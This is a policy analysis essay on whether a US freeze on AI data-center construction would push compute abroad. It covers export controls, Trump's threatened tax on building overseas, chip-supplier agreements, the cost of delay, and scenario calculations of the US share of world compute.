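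Without a vote in Congress, the American government could try to stop chips, money and model weights from leaving the country. Advanced chips fall under export controls, and carrying them abroad counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so the government could require a license and refuse to grant it. The president could also invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that allows the government to block transactions involving foreign interests during a declared emergency. Redwood Research expects the act to cover transfers of money and of model weights.

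It would be close to impossible for a frontier AI company to leave the United States in secret, because it would need millions of chips and smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand. A company could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but it would lose most of its compute, its American investors and access to any bank that does business in the United States. The US government could also press chipmakers, which depend on American tools and software, not to supply the company.

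These are strong reasons to doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic could move to another country against the government's wishes, but much weaker reasons to expect computing to stay. A company facing a construction freeze can keep its headquarters in California and build its next data center in Canada, as American companies already do. Redwood Research expects even a gradual move to provoke a backlash. It points out that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have made companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but that rule never took effect.

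People would also be harder to keep in the United States than chips. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money, but doubts that their knowledge would be enough to compete with American companies. This doubt is plausible for the first year or two. But researchers who left American laboratories now lead AI work at ByteDance and Tencent, which suggests that over a longer period experienced people can be very useful to a rival that already has chips and money.

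The argument also depends on a government that has the power to keep projects in the country and wants to use it. State governments can't control exports, so Texas or New York could impose a freeze but couldn't stop projects from moving abroad. A federal freeze could become law against the wishes of the president who has to enforce it, and that president might welcome American data centers in Canada as a way to limit the damage from the freeze.

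Washington's treatment of chip sales to China shows how much the government's willingness to restrict exports can change. IFP estimated that the January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 and similar chips could allow exports of up to one million chips. Redwood Research replies that chip sales benefit American companies, whereas the departure of a frontier company would benefit almost nobody in the United States. That distinction is fair for a whole company, but less so for data centers, because Nvidia would profit from selling chips to sites abroad.

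A freeze would also weaken a condition of the H200 rule, which requires exporters to certify that their sales to China will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers. Exporters could certify this much more easily if American customers had nowhere to put new chips. Unless Congress or the president closed this route, a freeze could send more American chips to China, the outcome Lacalle fears.

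### Trump's threat to stop building abroad

President Trump wants to stop American companies from building data centers abroad even without a freeze at home. At a press conference on November 20, 2026, he first said his administration would not allow it, then said companies could build abroad but would pay "a tremendous tax." *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out a proposed site in Finland. He argued that China would take over data centers built in other countries. According to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, he had not yet told his officials about the plan.

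No rule appears to have followed. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) notes that the White House's summary of the press conference did not explain how a ban would work. A tax would be especially difficult to impose. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) explains that only Congress can create one, and that the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. An ordinary tariff would also not apply to a data center in Finland, because the data center is not an import.

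A ban might be easier to impose than a tax. Redwood Research argues that the tariff ruling does not affect IEEPA's use for outright restrictions. The administration could also use export licenses, since new data centers need chips. If it ended the November rule's exemption for American companies in countries such as Malaysia, officials could refuse chips to particular sites.

Google's project in Finland suggests that a company that builds abroad to avoid delays and local opposition may face both there too. In September, Trump wrote that Google had chosen Finland because American permits seemed too hard to get, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). Google had announced €13 billion of investment there over two years, though not all of it for data centers. But Finnish authorities halted work on its new sites that month because the company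 had cleared more than 500 hectares of forest without the required environmental study. Journal de l'Économie's *Finlande, un chantier de data center Google suspendu après l'abattage illégal* (2026) adds that the Finnish government is considering a law that would put data centers last in line for electricity.

Barring American companies from building data centers abroad could also help foreign companies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* points out that some governments require certain data to stay in their territory, so American companies could lose those markets. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) suggests that the threat could speed up homegrown development in the Gulf, where Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, plans more than six gigawatts of data centers by 2034. The head of Strataphy,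 a Saudi cooling company that competes with American suppliers, said limits on them would be "fantastic news for us." These projects would still need American chips, so Washington would keep some control over them, though less than over a site owned by Google.

### Would chip producers supply a compute haven?

A government could try to attract AI developers who want to escape regulation, much as a tax haven attracts money. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls such a place a "compute haven" and argues that it would struggle to get chips. Many steps in AI chip production have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods that international nuclear export rules cover. If the supplier countries had their own rules for frontier AI, they would have little reason to supply a country that undercut those rules.

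Belfield proposes turning this into a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met agreed safety standards, which an international agency would monitor. A haven could not prepare by stockpiling, because its chips would soon be out of date. Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and independent chip industries. But export controls already create these incentives, and in 2024 Belfield thought an independent supply chain was years or decades away.

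The agreement would keep relocated data centers out of the least regulated countries, but it would not keep them in the United States. Suppliers would refuse to sell chips to a haven because it was unsafe. If the United States froze data centers because of electricity prices, Taiwan and South Korea would have no similar reason to stop selling chips to Finland or Canada. Even if the freeze was about safety, countries with acceptable rules could still buy chips under Belfield's plan, and American companies could build there.

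A freeze in the United States would also put suppliers under financial pressure. About three-quarters of new AI compute has been going there, so chipmakers would lose most of their AI sales. It would be a lot to ask them to turn away their remaining customers too. They might agree if they shared the fear behind the freeze, or if the US government threatened or paid them.

### What a delay costs

When a government blocks a project, a company can move it abroad or wait. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model in June 2026 that helps compare these choices. It estimates the value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over 12 years. The inputs are the cost of chips, construction and power equipment; running costs such as electricity and staff; taxes and tax incentives; the time from approval to operation; and the revenue from selling computing time. Much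 of the information is confidential, so the model relies mainly on public data, and its comparisons are more useful than its exact figures.

In the United States, the data center is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose under different changes.

| Change | Loss, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about 550 |
| Electricity prices double | 441 |
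| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

How soon the site opens matters more than electricity prices or taxes because it earns nearly $200 million a month at first. A year's delay postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue, but the owner loses less than that because most of the money still comes in later and the owner can put off buying the chips, the largest expense. Chips and servers cost a similar amount everywhere, so cheap land or labor abroad makes little difference.

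A one-year delay reduces the project's value by about 5.5%, enough to drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. In the model's basic scenario, the Emirates already have a 3.5% advantage over the United States, so a developer facing a one-year American freeze would gain about 9% by building in the Emirates.

The war with Iran could reverse that choice. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long conflict would make a site in the Emirates worth 7.8% less than one in the United States. Waiting out a one-year freeze would then be slightly better than moving to the Gulf. But if each year of delay costs about the same, a developer who expected an open-ended moratorium to last three years would lose about 16% by waiting, more than the loss from building in the Emirates even during a long war. Companies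 that train their own models could lose more than estimated, because a delay also holds back their research.

Higher returns don't necessarily bring data centers. The Emirates ranked first in the model's basic scenario, but the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. American customers, existing sites and U.S. control over chip exports evidently matter too. The model also covers only one project at a time. If hundreds of American projects moved to Finland or Canada, they would wait for the same grid connections and builders, and those countries would lose much of their advantage in speed.

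### A one-year freeze in numbers

To illustrate how much a freeze could change, suppose the world has 100 units of compute, 75 of them in the United States. The total grows 2.5-fold a year, and three-quarters of the additions normally go to the United States. In the first year, the world would therefore add 150 units, 112.5 in the United States and 37.5 elsewhere.

If the United States adds no compute for a year and all 112.5 units it would have added move abroad, the world still reaches 250 units, but the American share falls from 75% to 30%. If none of them moves, the world has only 137.5 units and the American share is 55%. Other countries then have the same amount of compute as they would have had without the freeze, and their share is higher only because the United States has less.

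Suppose that after the freeze ends, the world adds as much compute each year as it would have without the freeze, 375 units in the first year and 937.5 in the second, and three-quarters of it again goes to the United States. The American share then recovers quickly in both cases.

| What happens to the frozen building | End of the freeze | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it moves abroad | 30% | 57% | 68% |
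| Half of it moves abroad | 39% | 63% | 70% |
| None of it moves | 55% | 70% | 73% |

The recovery comes from growth. If everything moves, other countries have 112.5 units more than they would have had, and that surplus stays the same size while the world total keeps rising. The loss in the American share, in percentage points, is

112.5 ÷ (100 × 2.5^*t*) × 100

where *t* is the number of years since the freeze began. This gives 45 points after one year, 18 after two and 7 after three. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the freeze would displace less at first, but the loss would fade more slowly, from 25 points to 17 and then 11. The extra units abroad would also wear out within three to six years unless their owners replaced them.

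The frozen construction could hardly all move abroad within a year. Other countries would have to install 150 units, four times the 37.5 they had planned, and a new site takes about two years to open even in the fastest countries. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that chip production had become the main limit on new compute by May 2026. A freeze would make chips easier to get by releasing those that American companies had ordered, so foreign operators with spare power and space could fill their sites sooner.

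Some chips might go into storage instead. If American companies kept all 112.5 units and installed them as soon as the freeze ended, along with the usual additions, the American share would return to 75% a year later. The companies would need buildings and power ready for more than a normal year's chips, and some of the stored chips would already be a generation old.

### If later building does not return

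The quick recovery depends on three-quarters of new building returning to the United States. If only half returns, and all new building moved abroad during the freeze, the American share rises from 30% to 42%, then to 47%, and levels off near 50%. Over time, a country's share of compute approaches its share of new building, so a lasting change in where companies build matters far more than what they moved during the freeze.

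In the most extreme case, companies build new sites in proportion to the compute each country already has, because they want to be near existing power lines, builders and customers. The American share then stays at 30% indefinitely because of a single year, even though nothing else about the United States has changed. This outcome is purely path dependence.

| After everything moves abroad | End of the freeze | One year later | Two years later |
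|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of new building is in the United States | 30% | 57% | 68% |
| Half of new building is in the United States | 30% | 42% | 47% |
| New building follows existing compute | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The difference is even clearer in the amount of compute abroad. Without a freeze, other countries would have 391 units after three years. With a freeze, they would have 503 units (29% more) if building then returned to normal, and 831 (more than twice as much) if half of new building stayed abroad. The difference from the no-freeze case, *A* − *N*, stays at 112.5 units in the first scenario and grows to 441 in the second.

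Construction might not recover immediately after a freeze, partly because equipment has long waiting lists. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, buyers of large electrical transformers in North America wait more than two years on average, and the turbine maker GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. If American developers gave up their orders during a freeze, foreign developers could take their places in line. The Americans would then have to rejoin at the back, so a one-year freeze could delay their projects by two years or more.

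Fear of another freeze could have a similar effect. A developer that had lost a year might put half of its new sites abroad as insurance, even if each was slightly less profitable. On the other hand, the United States would still have its customers and existing data centers, and it may soon be able to build faster. On December 3, Trump signed a law that shortens federal reviews of energy projects. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, reports that the law also requires new data centers to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply, which could reduce opposition to them.

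A share of around two-thirds two years after a short, clearly temporary freeze seems more likely to me than a permanent fall to 30%.

The frozen projects could not all move abroad in a year, and most of the reasons for building in the United States would remain afterward.

### Who hosts the compute and who owns it

These shares count chips by location, regardless of who owns them. Suppose, for simplicity, that before the freeze American companies own all the compute in the United States and none elsewhere. If they build the frozen projects abroad, the United States hosts 30% of the world's compute at the end of the freeze, but American companies still own 75%. If foreign companies buy the chips and build the projects instead, the American-owned share is also 30%.

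| What happens during the freeze | Hosted in the United States | Owned by American companies | World compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies build abroad | 30% | 75% | 250 |
| Foreign companies build abroad | 30% | 30% | 250 |
| Nobody builds the frozen projects | 55% | 55% | 137.5 |

This affects how to judge Trump's threat. If the United States froze projects at home and barred its companies from building abroad, but still let Nvidia sell chips to foreign buyers, foreign companies could take over the frozen projects. American companies would lose far more than if the government had let them build in Finland.

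A company that owns a data center abroad does not fully control it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that the host government can tax the data center, inspect it, require local partners and make rules about its data. They think a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could gain influence if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off. The host still depends on the owner for new chips and updated models, so each side could hurt the other.

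The worst outcome depends on the purpose of the freeze. A government that mainly wants American companies to stay ahead would prefer them to build abroad. One that wants to slow AI down would prefer that nobody build the projects, because moving them leaves the world with as much compute as before and puts more of it beyond the reach of American law.

### A limit that chip suppliers share

The result changes if the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking tools join the limit. If they stopped delivering new AI chips to anyone for a year, only countries with their own production, mainly China, could add compute. Huawei will probably make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so 6 units, or 4% of the world's normal additions, is a generous estimate of what would be added. The world would end the year with 106 units instead of 250, and the United States would still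 have 71% of the total.

A shared limit therefore slows AI much more than a unilateral one, and the United States loses much less of its lead. But suppliers would have to give up more sales than under Belfield's agreement, which would let approved countries keep buying.

A one-year limit would also make Chinese chips more valuable. During that year, China would be the only large source of new AI chips, and countries outside the agreement would want to buy them. One year is too short to build a chip factory. If buyers expected the limit to last ten years, Chinese chipmakers could invest with much more confidence, and other governments might help fund that investment. A long shared limit would need to keep restricting chipmaking tools as well as chips, or it could create independent producers whose chips would eventually make the limit ineffective.
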